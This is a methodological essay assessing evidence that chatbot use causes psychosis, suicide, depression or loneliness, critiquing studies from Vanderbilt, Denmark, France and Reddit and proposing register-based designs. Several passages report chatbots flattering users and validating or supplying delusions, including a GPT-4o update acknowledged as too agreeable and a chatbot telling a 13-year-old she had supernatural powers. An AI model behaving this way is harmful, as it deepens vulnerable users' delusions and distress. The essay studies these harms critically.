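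*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. The search covered 215,712 patients who had received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026. Keyword searches and manual review left 73 patients who had both a psychosis diagnosis and a relevant mention of AI in their notes. For 28 of them, the notes described chatbot use that made the psychosis worse, which the researchers call "AI psychosis". Another 17 had used chatbots in neutral ways, such as finding recipes, and the other 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use.

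Seventeen of the 28 patients with AI psychosis were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of the 17 neutral users and eight of the 28 who only had delusions about AI. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, suggests in Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) that people whose psychosis is just beginning are confused by what is happening to them and look to the chatbot for answers. This is plausible, but the way clinicians take notes could produce the same pattern. When someone becomes psychotic for the first time, a doctor will usually ask the family what changed in recent months. A patient who has had schizophrenia for ten years may never get that question, but has had ten years of appointments at which to mention a neutral use of a chatbot, such as asking for a recipe.

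The researchers also sorted the 28 cases by the chatbot's apparent role. They classed it as an "amplifier" of existing symptoms in 18 cases, as the object of the delusion in six, and as a "catalyst" that set off symptoms in someone previously healthy in only three. If this pattern is typical, chatbots could do considerable harm without much change in the number of people who develop psychosis. Researchers would then need to look at how long episodes last, or how often they lead to hospital admission, as well as counting new cases.

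### Whether Vanderbilt's figure agrees with OpenAI's

Twenty-eight patients out of 215,712 is 0.013%. Bergson and colleagues write that this "converges with" OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. But OpenAI's estimate is more than five times as high, and the two figures measure different things.

| Source | People counted | Out of whom | Period | Share |
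|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania in their messages | Active ChatGPT users worldwide | One week | 0.07% |
| Bergson and colleagues | Patients with a psychosis diagnosis and notes of a chatbot making it worse | Mental health patients at one US medical centre | About 40 months | 0.013% |
| Olsen and colleagues | Patients with notes of possible harm of any psychiatric kind | Psychiatric patients in one Danish region | About 33 months | 0.07% |

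OpenAI's figure includes people who were already ill and whom ChatGPT may not have affected. The Vanderbilt figure includes only patients whose clinicians thought a chatbot had made them worse. Its denominator is everyone who received mental health care, including people with depression or anxiety, although Bergson and colleagues describe the figure as conditional on a psychosis diagnosis. If 5% of the 215,712 patients had a psychotic disorder, the share among those patients would be 0.26%, twenty times the reported figure.

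The difference in time matters even more. The Vanderbilt search covered about 176 weeks. If the same ChatGPT users showed signs of psychosis or mania in every one of those weeks, they would make up 0.07% of users over the whole period. If each person showed signs for only four weeks and someone else then took their place, about 3% of users would have shown signs at some point, more than 200 times Vanderbilt's figure. The two results could differ by a factor of five to several hundred, depending on how long the signs last, so neither confirms the other.

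The Danish figure happens to match OpenAI's almost exactly, since 38 out of 53,974 is also 0.07%. But it includes patients with eating disorders and obsessions, and only 11 of the 38 had delusions as their main problem. For a real test, a group of patients would have to consent to having their medical records linked to their conversations. Researchers could then see how many people flagged by OpenAI's classifier have a diagnosis, and how many patients who talk about their delusions with a chatbot have this recorded in their notes.

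### Reports from people who believe a chatbot harmed them

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts that the Human Line Project, a support group, had collected through its website between August 2025 and February 2026. People who believed a chatbot had harmed them wrote 95, and relatives, partners or others wrote the rest. Clinicians found clear descriptions of delusions in 102 accounts, and in about half of those the chatbot had validated the beliefs. Companionship was the most common reason for use, at 20%. Four accounts, all second-hand, described a suicide.

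Because the form was for reporting harm, the collection cannot show how common harm is among users. The accounts also differ greatly by who wrote them. Social isolation appears in 57% of all accounts, but the share is 54 percentage points higher in accounts by relatives and others than in accounts by users. Relatives may notice a withdrawal that the user does not. They may also be more likely to write when the user has withdrawn from them.

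Only 86 of the accounts date the start of the harm, and most of those dates fall between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that in April OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, too ready to flatter and agree with users. That month ChatGPT also gained the ability to draw on earlier conversations. The dates are consistent with these changes having done harm.

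The dates also fit the form's opening on 7 August 2025. Someone whose crisis began in May or June would probably still have been looking for help in August, while someone who recovered in 2024 had less reason to search for a support group. People who fell ill in December 2025 had only a few weeks to find the form before collection ended. The dates could therefore cluster in mid-2025 even if the rate of harm was constant. Morrin and colleagues could partly check this by comparing when each account arrived with when the harm began. If people who wrote in January 2026 also mostly dated their crises to the previous spring and summer, the form's opening date would be a weaker explanation.

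Surveys of clinicians can cover people who never contact a support group, but they can make a rare problem look common. *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results* (JMIR Publications) reports that one in three mental health professionals who responded in early 2026 had encountered AI psychosis. The survey received only 97 responses, from members of a society with a particular interest in technology. If each respondent had seen 300 patients, a rate of one case in about 740 patients would be enough for a third of respondents to have encountered at least one. *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) reports that the *New York Times* heard from more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists, and that most of the experiences they described were negative. Nobody can calculate a rate from their accounts without knowing how many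 patients they saw.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander tried to get around this problem for his post *In Search Of AI Psychosis* by asking readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, about their friends and family. According to lennxa's summary of the post, *In search of AI psychosis*, he estimated from 4,156 responses that between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 people develop AI psychosis each year, depending on how strictly one defines it. The method is sensible because readers can report cases that never reached a clinic or a newspaper. But if each reader knew 100 people well enough to answer, the survey covered about 416,000 people, and a rate of 1 in 100,000 would correspond to only about four cases. That rate could change by half if two readers judged the cause of a relative's breakdown differently.

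### How growing awareness raises the count

As more clinicians ask about chatbots, the number of recorded cases can rise much faster than the number of actual cases. Suppose 100 patients a year have delusions that a chatbot makes worse. If clinicians record 5% of these cases in the first year, 15% in the second and 40% in the third, researchers will find 5, then 15, then 40. The count rises eightfold while the actual number of cases stays the same. The Danish researchers found that notes mentioning chatbots became more frequent over time, and one of them, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, says in Aarhus University's *New research* that growing awareness among staff probably explains part of the increase. He also thinks the study found only a small fraction of the cases. Both can be true, since clinicians in the example still leave 60 of the 100 cases unrecorded in the third year.

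The count would rise as chatbot use grew, even if chatbots were harmless. People with psychosis have long built delusions around the technology of their day, including radio and television. As more patients use ChatGPT, more of those who become ill for other reasons will have talked to it about their delusions.

These two trends could explain why clinicians documented 24 of the Vanderbilt study's 28 cases after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The months after the release make up 57% of the period the researchers searched, so about 16 cases would fall in them even if clinicians recorded cases at a constant rate. If chatbot use was on average twice as common after the release as before, and clinicians were twice as likely to record it, the expected number would be about 24. Both assumptions are modest for a technology that few people had heard of in 2022. This pattern is therefore no evidence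 that GPT-4o did harm, though it may have.

Psychiatric News reports that the researchers searched the records after seeing more patients with AI-related delusions. A hospital that investigates because it happens to have had several cases will tend to have a higher rate than the average hospital. Hospitals that saw no cases are unlikely to publish a study about them.

Clinics could largely solve the awareness problem by asking every new patient the same questions about chatbot use from a fixed date, regardless of diagnosis. In past records, researchers could check whether mentions of harmless chatbot use, such as for recipes and homework, rose as fast as mentions of harm. If they did, wider use and more thorough notes would be the more likely explanation for the rise in recorded harm. This check is imperfect because news coverage of AI psychosis probably makes clinicians more alert to delusions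 than to everyday chatbot use.

### Mechanisms, vulnerable people and dates

Unlike a death register, a chat log can show what a chatbot told someone and in what order. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at a London emergency department with grandiose delusions and hallucinations. Her parents had found thousands of messages going back three months, in which a chatbot suggested that she had supernatural powers. This is good evidence that a chatbot can supply the content of a delusion. But the girl also had a fever, a racing heart and a week of total insomnia, so her doctors had to look for physical causes too. The log cannot show whether she would have become psychotic without the chatbot.

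In another case report, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, doctors concluded that a chatbot had reinforced the delusions of a patient whose psychosis had another primary cause, and they thought it had also influenced how the patient engaged with treatment. Such cases suggest what to measure. If chatbots lead people to reject treatment, for example, researchers should look for longer delays before patients receive care.

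Several clinicians have proposed a more general mechanism. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of users who drift over days or weeks towards delusions or a suicidal crisis. If this is right, the length and continuity of conversations should matter more than how often someone opens the app, which researchers can test. They can also test part of the mechanism without patients, by having a simulated user express increasingly delusional beliefs to a chatbot and recording its replies. Bergson and colleagues cite experiments in which GPT-4o did particularly badly in long conversations of this kind, while the later GPT-5.2 Instant was more likely to challenge the delusions. These experiments show that the products differ, but they don't measure how many people either one has harmed.

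A single patient's history can sometimes give stronger evidence about cause. Drug safety researchers look for a reaction that disappears when a patient stops taking a drug and returns when the patient takes it again. A psychiatrist might similarly see delusions fade after a patient stops using a chatbot and return after the patient starts using it again. But patients often lose access to their phones at the same time as they start medication and leave a stressful situation, and a relapse may lead them to use the chatbot again.

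Case evidence can also help researchers decide which people and periods to study. The Vanderbilt results give reason to look closely at people in their first psychotic episode, and the Human Line Project accounts give reason to look at spring 2025. Because the cases that suggested these ideas cannot also confirm them, researchers would have to specify the group, dates and outcome in advance and then test the ideas on other data, such as hospital admissions in a country whose records nobody has yet searched for mentions of chatbots.

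### Reports of prevented suicides

Some people credit a chatbot with keeping them alive. Speaking of Suicide quotes a woman who showed ChatGPT her suicide note and said it disputed each of her reasons for dying, using what she had told it in earlier conversations. Such conversations are evidence of how a chatbot might help, just as the logs in lawsuits are evidence of how one might harm. Freedenthal believes the users she has spoken to, but she also mentions that a viral story about ChatGPT saving someone from a heart attack was a hoax, apparently written by ChatGPT.

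She also cites a 2024 survey by Maples and colleagues of 1,006 students who used Replika, in which 30 (3%) said that the chatbot had stopped them from attempting suicide. They volunteered this without being asked about suicide, which is a reason to take their answers seriously. But the survey could reach only living students who had used the app for some time, so it would have missed anyone who had died after Replika pushed them towards suicide, and probably many who had found the app upsetting and stopped using it.

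Most people who consider suicide survive without a chatbot's help. The CDC estimates that 14.3 million American adults seriously thought about suicide in 2024 and 2.2 million attempted it, so about 85% of those who thought about it did not make an attempt that year. A student who confides in Replika during a crisis and is alive a month later might have survived without it, even if she sincerely credits the app.

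In 2024 there were 48,824 suicides and 2.2 million suicide attempts by adults, or roughly one death for every 45 attempts. If all 30 students were right that Replika kept them from attempting suicide, and their attempts would have been about as lethal as average, it prevented 30 attempts but probably no more than one death.

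## Comparing users with non-users and with themselves

In France, 40% of people who use AI for company or emotional support say they are always or often lonely, compared with 18% of everyone else, according to the research centre CRÉDOC. Among people with four or five of the complaints it asked about, such as insomnia, nervousness and depression, 17% use AI this way, compared with 6% of people with none. CRÉDOC surveyed people only once, so neither comparison can show whether the chatbot use or the unhappiness came first, though the first can be read as chatbots making people lonely and the second as unhappy people turning to chatbots.

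### Surveys at a single point in time

Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) analysed a survey of 20,847 people from April and May 2025 in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*. About 10% of respondents used AI at least once a day. The survey measured depression with the PHQ-9, nine questions about the previous two weeks that give a total from 0 to 27. A score of 10 or more indicates at least moderate depression. Daily users scored 1.08 points higher than people who never used AI, after adjustment for age, gender, education, income, race and type of area. The 95% confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.55 to 1.62. Daily users also had 29% higher odds of at least moderate depression.

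A small amount of reverse causation could produce this association. In the unadjusted data, 12.5% of people with at least moderate depression used AI daily, compared with about 9.6% of the others. If three in every 100 depressed people had started using AI daily because they felt low, that would explain the whole difference, even if AI had made no one more depressed.

Confounding could also produce an association between chatbot use and depression. Someone who lost a job in March might feel depressed in April and have more time to talk to a chatbot. Earlier psychiatric diagnoses could also affect both, and the survey had no information on them. Perlis and colleagues write that their results are "equally consistent" with depression leading to AI use, or with neither causing the other.

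The more detailed results also leave the direction of causation unclear. Personal use of AI was associated with depression, while use for work or school was not. Harm from personal conversations could explain this, but so could reverse causation, because people often use AI at work because the job requires it, whatever their mood. People who used AI several times a day scored 0.86 points above non-users, slightly less than those who used it once a day. If each additional conversation did harm, the more frequent users should score higher, but the two confidence intervals overlap so much that this is only weak evidence against harm.

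In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI. Those who used it more intensively reported higher wellbeing, but those who used it mainly for companionship reported lower wellbeing than other users. Those seeking companionship also tended to have fewer close friends and relatives, so some may have been unhappy before they started using the app.

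### Surveys that return to the same people

Repeated surveys can show which change came first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times over a year. When people increased their use of chatbots for company, they tended to report more emotional isolation afterwards, as measured by a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but greater chatbot use did not predict a later loss of connection.

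Folk and Dunn describe the analysis as exploratory and urge caution. The order of events is also weaker evidence of causation than it seems, because an earlier problem can lead to both chatbot use and later loneliness. For example, a woman whose marriage starts to fail in March may download a companion app in April and feel lonelier in July, when her husband moves out.

Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) later tried to get closer to an experiment in *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes*, using three waves of survey data collected between June 2024 and January 2025. In target trial emulation, the method they used, researchers first write down the randomised trial they would have liked to run, including who could take part, what each group would do and when follow-up would begin. They then look in existing data for people who happened to do what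 one group or the other would have done. Because nobody assigned these people at random, the researchers typically weight some of them more heavily so that the two groups resemble each other in everything the survey measured at the start.

Perlis and colleagues compared people who used AI at least several times a week with people who used it less often or not at all. At follow-up, the frequent users' PHQ-9 scores had changed by −0.18 points relative to the others', a difference toward less depression. The confidence interval ran from −0.94 to 0.59, so the data are compatible with a modest benefit, no effect or a small harm. The researchers, quoted in HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression*, conclude that confounding may explain the earlier association and that average effects are probably modest.

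That reading is reasonable, but weighting cannot balance the groups on things the survey did not ask about. The analysis also treats all frequent use as one treatment, although one person may be drafting emails and another confiding in ChatGPT every night. If a tenth of frequent users confided in it, and this raised their scores by two points, the group's average would rise by just 0.2 points.

Most participants also dropped out, with only 3,109 of the 19,099 people in the first survey (16.3%) responding again. If the people whom AI had made most depressed were the least likely to respond again, the remaining sample would make users look healthier than they are. Weighting can correct for this only if measured characteristics predict who drops out.

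Many frequent users had presumably been using AI for months before the first survey. If AI had made them more depressed in 2023 and they had stayed that way, their scores would not have changed much during the study, so an analysis of change would have missed the effect. The survey of 20,847 people would still have picked up this lasting difference. A study that enrolled people when they first started using a chatbot would avoid this problem.

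An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. If frequent users returned for the follow-up at the same rate as everyone else, about 470 of them took part. If AI had made one in 50 of them, about nine people, severely depressed and raised their scores by ten points, the frequent users' average score would have risen by only 0.2 points, well within the confidence interval. Perlis and colleagues also used a machine-learning method to search for groups with unusual effects and found no significant differences. But nine people are too few for any method to reveal much about a rare reaction, and the researchers say they cannot rule out large effects in a very small group.

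### Replika users on Reddit

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined Replika users who post on Reddit, a better sample for studying companionship than people who use ChatGPT for everything. The researchers searched the main Replika forum for people who had written "my Replika" or "my Rep" and found 3,451. They treated each person's first post or comment in any Replika forum as the start of exposure, and collected everything that person had written on Reddit in the year before and the year after.

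The researchers assembled three comparison groups. The first was people who posted in forums about ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and the second was people who posted about Amazon's and Google's voice assistants. The third came from forums about films and cute animals and had not posted about AI. People in the third group had no starting date, so the researchers gave them artificial dates with a distribution similar to that of the real ones.

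The researchers then matched users with non-users. They used people's posting habits, vocabulary and earlier signs of distress to estimate each person's probability of being a Replika user, known as a propensity score, and compared only people with similar scores. This left 1,984 Replika users. Matching reduced the largest difference between the groups on any characteristic from 0.42 standard deviations to 0.23. That is just within the customary limit of 0.25, but the groups were still far from identical.

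The researchers inferred whether Reddit users were suicidal from the language of their posts, using classifiers trained on forums such as r/SuicideWatch. The classifiers were right about 90% of the time on test posts. The researchers used difference-in-differences to compare the change in each group. The share of posts that resembled suicidal language rose by 0.61 to 1.39 percentage points more among Replika users than in the comparison groups. The share that resembled lonely language rose by 0.44 to 0.58 points more, and language associated with depression and stress also increased. Replika users also began to write more about other people, which the researchers regard as a possible benefit.

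The main difficulty is that people may start using a companion just when something else has made their distress worse. One of the 18 companion users Yuan and colleagues interviewed had lost his partner and described setting up a chatbot that resembled her. A man like this might normally use suicidal language in 1% of his posts, then in 5% for the three months after his partner's death, before returning to 1%. If he first posted in a Replika forum in the week after her death, his average would be 1% for the year before and 2% for the year after. That increase of one percentage point is about as large as the effect in the study, and it would appear even if Replika had no effect on him, or if it had shortened his grief from six months to three.

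Matching cannot account for a sudden crisis that leads someone to start posting about a chatbot. A man whose partner has just died may have looked like any other Reddit user until the death. Yuan and colleagues checked that the groups had followed parallel trends beforehand, but a crisis that began a few days before the first post would hardly affect a year of earlier data. The comparison users in film and animal forums were given artificial start dates, which fell on ordinary days when they happened to post. A better comparison might be people who joined a forum about bereavement or divorce in the same month and never mentioned a chatbot.

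The first post may also come long after the first conversation. Some people probably used Replika happily for months and joined the forum only when something went wrong, such as when the company removed erotic roleplay from the app in early 2023. Their year "before" would then include months of Replika use.

Changes in subject matter could also cause classification errors. By definition, the Replika group posted in Replika forums only after the starting date, and there they wrote about love, loss and loneliness. If the analysis includes these posts, the share classified as lonely could rise without anyone feeling lonelier. The effects are small enough for this to matter. If a classifier wrongly flags 10% of ordinary posts, flagging 11% of the new ones would be enough to produce a one-point rise. Repeating the analysis without the Replika forums would be an easy check.

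### What randomised trials add

When people are randomly assigned to use a chatbot or not, a crisis cannot affect which group they are in. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The trial included 12,365 people, according to *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The conversation group became lonelier and less satisfied with their lives than the control group. They also reported more depressed mood and ate more dinners alone, even though they rated the conversations as pleasant.

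*Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026) set out the study's outcomes and methods in advance, which limits the researchers' freedom to pick out striking results. It gave reasons to expect either benefit or harm, since conversations with AI might help people make sense of their feelings or encourage them to dwell on their problems. The researchers planned for about 8,000 people to finish, enough for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.06 standard deviations. If scores on the three-item loneliness scale have a standard deviation of two, that effect is 0.12 points, equivalent to about one person in eight scoring one point higher.

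The researchers mainly compared people they had asked to talk to AI with people they had not asked. If only half of the first group followed the instructions, the effect of the conversations themselves would be about twice the difference between the groups. The researchers had to rely on participants' own reports of how often they complied.

The control group also had no new daily task, so it is hard to know how much of the effect came from AI. Spending a month reflecting on personal problems might make people lonelier even on paper. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with first-year students that included a group who wrote a one-sentence journal entry each day. Students who used the chatbot were in a less negative mood afterwards than those who kept the journal. But after two weeks, only students who had texted with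 another student were less lonely. De Freitas points out in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) that these pairs had met briefly in person first, which may have given human texting an advantage.

De Freitas also describes experiments in which a conversation with an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as one with a human stranger. Over a week of daily use, the relief returned each day but did not build up. This is compatible with the French result, because someone can feel better after each conversation and still be lonelier at the end of the month, especially if the conversations replace dinners with friends.

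In the newest trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness (β = −0.10, p = 0.03), and participants spent more time socialising and met more people in person. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they resumed using AI (β = −0.16, p = 0.02), and they may have kept up their new contacts. But a p-value of 0.03 is modest evidence, and participants knew which group they were in, so those who expected a break from AI to help might have reported less loneliness.

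Most of these participants (84.4%) used AI mainly to get things done. Some asked other people when they could not ask ChatGPT. Total chatbot use is a poor measure of companionship, but this trial suggests that it may affect isolation even when people don't use chatbots for company. The trial also shows how an effect could spread beyond users, because a colleague who gets fewer questions also has less company.

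A trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology is of limited use for judging whether chatbots cause loneliness, because it had no group that went without a chatbot. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks in one of nine combinations of text or voice and type of conversation. They found no significant differences in loneliness or socialising between the groups. Participants who used ChatGPT more did worse, but they chose how much to use it, so this comparison has the same selection problem as a survey.

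The French and American trials both suggest that more AI use makes people somewhat lonelier, at least over a few weeks. They make it less likely that reverse causation explains everything in the surveys, but they also give reason to doubt very large effects. In some of Yuan and colleagues' comparisons, Replika users had roughly twice the loneliness language of matched users, a far bigger difference than a coefficient of 0.10 would suggest, although the two measures are not directly comparable. The trials are less informative about people who seek out a companion because they have nobody else to call, since many participants in the French trial had conversations they would not otherwise have chosen.

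### Why these trials cannot measure suicide or psychosis

At the US suicide rate, researchers would expect about 0.13 suicides among the French trial's 12,365 participants in 28 days. They would have to repeat the trial seven or eight times to expect one suicide across both groups. They would expect a first episode of psychosis in about one trial out of four. In Zhao and colleagues' two-week trial of 625 people, they would expect about 0.003 suicides.

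Volunteers are also unlikely to be the people at greatest risk. Someone in the early stages of psychosis may not sign up for an online study or complete its final questionnaire, and ethics committees often require researchers to exclude people who are suicidal. If a participant becomes suicidal during a trial, the researchers should get them help, which changes the outcome the researchers wanted to observe.

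Researchers cannot estimate suicides from a change in loneliness without knowing how many suicides result from a small rise in loneliness that lasts a month. Lonely people die by suicide more often, but they also differ from other people in health, income and many other ways, so the association does not provide that number.

### Linking chatbot records to health registers

To study suicide and psychosis directly, researchers need records from very large numbers of people over several years. Nobody has yet done this for chatbots at scale. The Nordic countries would suit such a study because residents have personal numbers that appear in hospital and death registers. Participants could agree to share when they used chatbots, and a classifier could sort their conversations by purpose so that no researcher had to read them. The registers would supply later diagnoses and deaths without another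 questionnaire, so the study would lose far fewer participants than the 84% who did not return to Perlis and colleagues' survey.

Usage records can reveal companionship use that a question about people's main reason for using an app misses. In Zhang and colleagues' Character.AI study, only 11.8% of the 1,131 participants named companionship as their main reason, but the researchers found at least one companionship conversation in 92.9% of the 237 chat histories that participants shared. Relying on consent can bias such records, because about four in five participants did not share their chats, and people with the most intimate or disturbing conversations may be the least willing to do so. In a register study, researchers could partly check for this bias by obtaining, with legal approval, anonymous totals for everyone they invited. If people who refused were admitted to psychiatric care at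 twice the rate of people who agreed, the results would not apply to everyone.

Researchers should also get participants' consent before any of the outcomes being studied occur. If they began with people who had already died, they would need permission from the families, and families who blamed a chatbot might be more willing than others to hand over the person's phone.

Even complete records can mislead if researchers divide people into users and non-users at the end of the study. Suppose that in a population of a million, 140 people die by suicide in a year, spread evenly, and half the population plans to start using a chatbot on 1 July. The chatbot has no effect on suicide, so 35 people from each half of the population die before July and another 35 from each die after. A researcher who then looks up who ever used the chatbot will count 35 deaths among users and 105 among non-users, because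 the 35 people who planned to use it but died before July never started. The chatbot will seem to cut suicide by two thirds. To avoid this, researchers have to count everyone's time before their first conversation as time without the chatbot.

Linked registers can help reduce selection bias, though not remove it, because they record earlier diagnoses, prescriptions and spells of unemployment. Researchers could also compare people who started using a companion with people of similar history who started using a meditation app in the same month. Both groups would include many people who had sought help, so a difference in later admissions would be harder to attribute to the distress that led them to seek it.

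The study would have to be large. Among 100,000 adults there are roughly 14 suicides and 27 first episodes of psychosis a year, and only a minority of these would involve people who used chatbots for company.

### Comparing people with themselves

Another way to deal with differences between people is to compare each person with themselves. Researchers would take people who had a psychotic episode and ask whether it tended to begin when they were using a chatbot heavily. Genes, childhood and long-standing loneliness are the same in heavy weeks and light weeks, so they cannot bias the comparison, even if nobody has measured them. If everyone has the same number of heavy weeks, the self-controlled rate ratio is

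*rate ratio = (episodes in heavy weeks / total heavy weeks) / (episodes in other weeks / total other weeks)*

where the totals add up the weeks of all patients. Suppose 200 patients each had one episode during a year, and each used a chatbot heavily for 13 of the 52 weeks. Together they had 2,600 heavy weeks and 7,800 others. If chatbots had no effect, about a quarter of the episodes, or 50, would begin in heavy weeks. Suppose instead that 80 did. The rate is then 80/2,600 in heavy weeks and 120/7,800 in the others, and the ratio is 2.0, with a confidence interval from about 1.5 to 2.7. Episodes were twice as likely to begin in a heavy week. A ratio below one would suggest that the chatbot protected people, which case reports can hardly ever show.

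In practice, patients differ in how much they use a chatbot. For someone with *h* heavy weeks and *l* other weeks, a rate ratio of *R* implies that

*probability that the episode begins in a heavy week = R × h / (R × h + l)*

With *R* = 2, *h* = 13 and *l* = 39, the probability is 0.4, or 80 of the 200 patients. Researchers look for the value of *R* that best fits all the patients together. People who always or never use the chatbot heavily add no information, nor do people who never had an episode. A population of about 740,000 would have 200 first episodes a year, but the researchers would need chatbot records from only those 200 people.

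The comparison fails if the illness changes how much people use the chatbot. Suppose chatbots have no effect, and for 160 of the patients heavy use is unrelated to the illness. A quarter of their episodes, or 40, will begin in heavy weeks by coincidence. The other 40 patients stop sleeping and grow suspicious of their friends some weeks before anyone recognises the illness, and they start talking to a chatbot through the night. All 40 of their recorded episodes fall in heavy weeks, so the total for heavy weeks is again 80.

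| What is true | Episodes in heavy weeks | Episodes in other weeks | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect, and symptoms do not change use | 50 | 150 | 1.0 |
| Heavy use doubles the risk | 80 | 120 | 2.0 |
| No effect, but early symptoms increase use in 40 patients | 80 | 120 | 2.0 |

Researchers could date each episode from the first symptoms, using interviews with the patient and family, though memories of when symptoms began are imprecise. This would be better than leaving out the last weeks before each diagnosis, when early symptoms are most likely. Psychosis often goes untreated for more than a year, so researchers might have to leave out most of the data, including the weeks when a chatbot could have done harm.

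Other phone use can help test whether sleeplessness explains the pattern. If it does, people should also spend more of the night watching videos before an episode. Ratios of 2.0 for chatbots and 1.9 for a video app would suggest sleeplessness, while 2.0 and 1.1 would strengthen the case that the chatbot contributed. The second result would still not be proof, because a person with grandiose ideas may turn to a chatbot rather than a video app in order to discuss them.

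Suicide requires a slightly different comparison, because there are no later weeks. Later weeks can also mislead after a psychiatric admission, since a ward may take away a patient's phone. Researchers can instead compare the week before the event with an earlier week. The ratio is the number of people who used the chatbot only in the week before the event, divided by the number who used it only in the earlier week. If 60 people used it only in the week before their death and 40 only in a week two months earlier, the ratio is 1.5. But chatbot use is growing, so some of this difference would appear in any group. If 55 people in a similar group of living people used it only in the later week and 50 only in the earlier one, growth alone produces a ratio of 1.1. Dividing 1.5 by 1.1 to correct for this growth gives about 1.4.

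Someone in a suicidal crisis may also open a chatbot to ask for help, which would raise the ratio even if the chatbot calmed most people down. The conversations can help establish whether the crisis or the chatbot use came first. If the first message of the week already describes a plan, the crisis came before that week's use. If the plan appears only after several days of talking, the chatbot could have contributed, although the person might just have taken that long to mention it.

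Self-controlled designs work best for effects that appear and fade quickly. If years of companion use gradually cut someone off from their friends, the resulting risk would be present in light weeks as well as heavy ones, and the ratio would stay near one. These designs can also overstate the population effect. In the example where heavy use doubled the risk, about 40 of the 200 episodes began when they did because of heavy use. Some of those patients might have become psychotic a few months later anyway, in which case the chatbot made them ill sooner but had little effect on how many people fell ill. This explanation is less plausible for suicides, because most people who survive a suicidal crisis do not later die by suicide.

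## National trends, comparisons between places and the ecological fallacy

Studies that compare people with each other, or with themselves at different times, usually miss any effect on people who don't use chatbots. A country's or county's suicide rate includes those people, and governments publish it every year, so anyone can plot it against chatbot adoption. A similar plot started much of the argument over lead and crime.

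### Nevin's national curves

Nevin (2000), in *How Lead Exposure Relates to Temporal Changes in IQ, Violent Crime, and Unwed Pregnancy*, calculated how much lead per person American refiners used in petrol each year from 1941 to 1987 and compared it with violent crime rates from 1960 to 1998. Because any effect of childhood lead on crime would take years to appear, he matched each year's crime rate with lead use in an earlier year. He tried every lag from 15 to 28 years and kept the one that fitted best.

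For violent crime as a whole, the best lag was 23 years, at which lead and the teenage unemployment rate explained 90% of the variation in the yearly crime rate. This share, called R², is 100% if a model reproduces every year's rate exactly and 0% if it is no more accurate than predicting the average rate for every year. Among individual crimes, the best lag ranged from 18 years for murder, with an R² of 60%, to 23 years for aggravated assault, with an R² of 89%.

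Nevin did have a check on the lag. If lead damages the brain in the first years of life, the best lag should be close to the age at which people commit the crime, and 23 years is. But almost any lag from 18 to 27 years would have seemed reasonable, because the most common age of people arrested for violent crime was between 18 and 21, depending on the year, and the median was between 22 and 26.

With a lag of 17 years and an adjustment for the legalisation of abortion, the same lead series also explains 96% of the variation in pregnancy rates among unmarried girls aged 15 to 17. Nevin counts this in favour of his theory because he thinks lead lowered children's intelligence, which left them with less foresight as teenagers. But we would also expect this result if the lead curve fits almost anything that rose from the 1960s and fell in the 1990s.

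### Why smooth curves fit so easily

Any two series that change by a constant amount each year have a correlation of exactly 1 or −1, whatever they measure. Lead and crime each rose for decades and then fell, so they are not straight lines, but a researcher who is free to choose the lag between them can shift one curve until the two peaks coincide. The rises then overlap, as do the falls, and the fit will be good as long as the two humps are about equally wide.

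Nevin's 39 years of crime data also contain much less information than 39 independent observations would, because crime in one year is usually close to crime in the year before. A common approximation is

*equivalent number of independent years = n × (1 − ab) / (1 + ab)*

where *n* is the number of years, *a* is the correlation between one year's lead and the next year's, and *b* is the same for crime. If both are 0.9, the 39 years are worth about four. With four independent observations of two unrelated things, an R² of 90% or more turns up about one time in 20. Nevin reports a p-value below 0.0001, but that calculation treats every year as new information. Choosing the best of 14 lags makes a good fit likelier still.

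*The relationship between atmospheric lead emissions and aggressive crime* (Taylor, Forbes and colleagues, 2016) compared lead in the air of six suburbs in New South Wales, Australia, with assault rates 15 to 24 years later, and reported the fit at each lag.

| Lag in years | Variation in assault rates explained by lead |
|---|---|
| 15 | 0.5% |
| 17 | 5.5% |
| 19 | 22.9% |
| 21 | 38.4% |
| 22 | 28.7% |
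| 23 | 5.1% |
| 24 | 7.7% |

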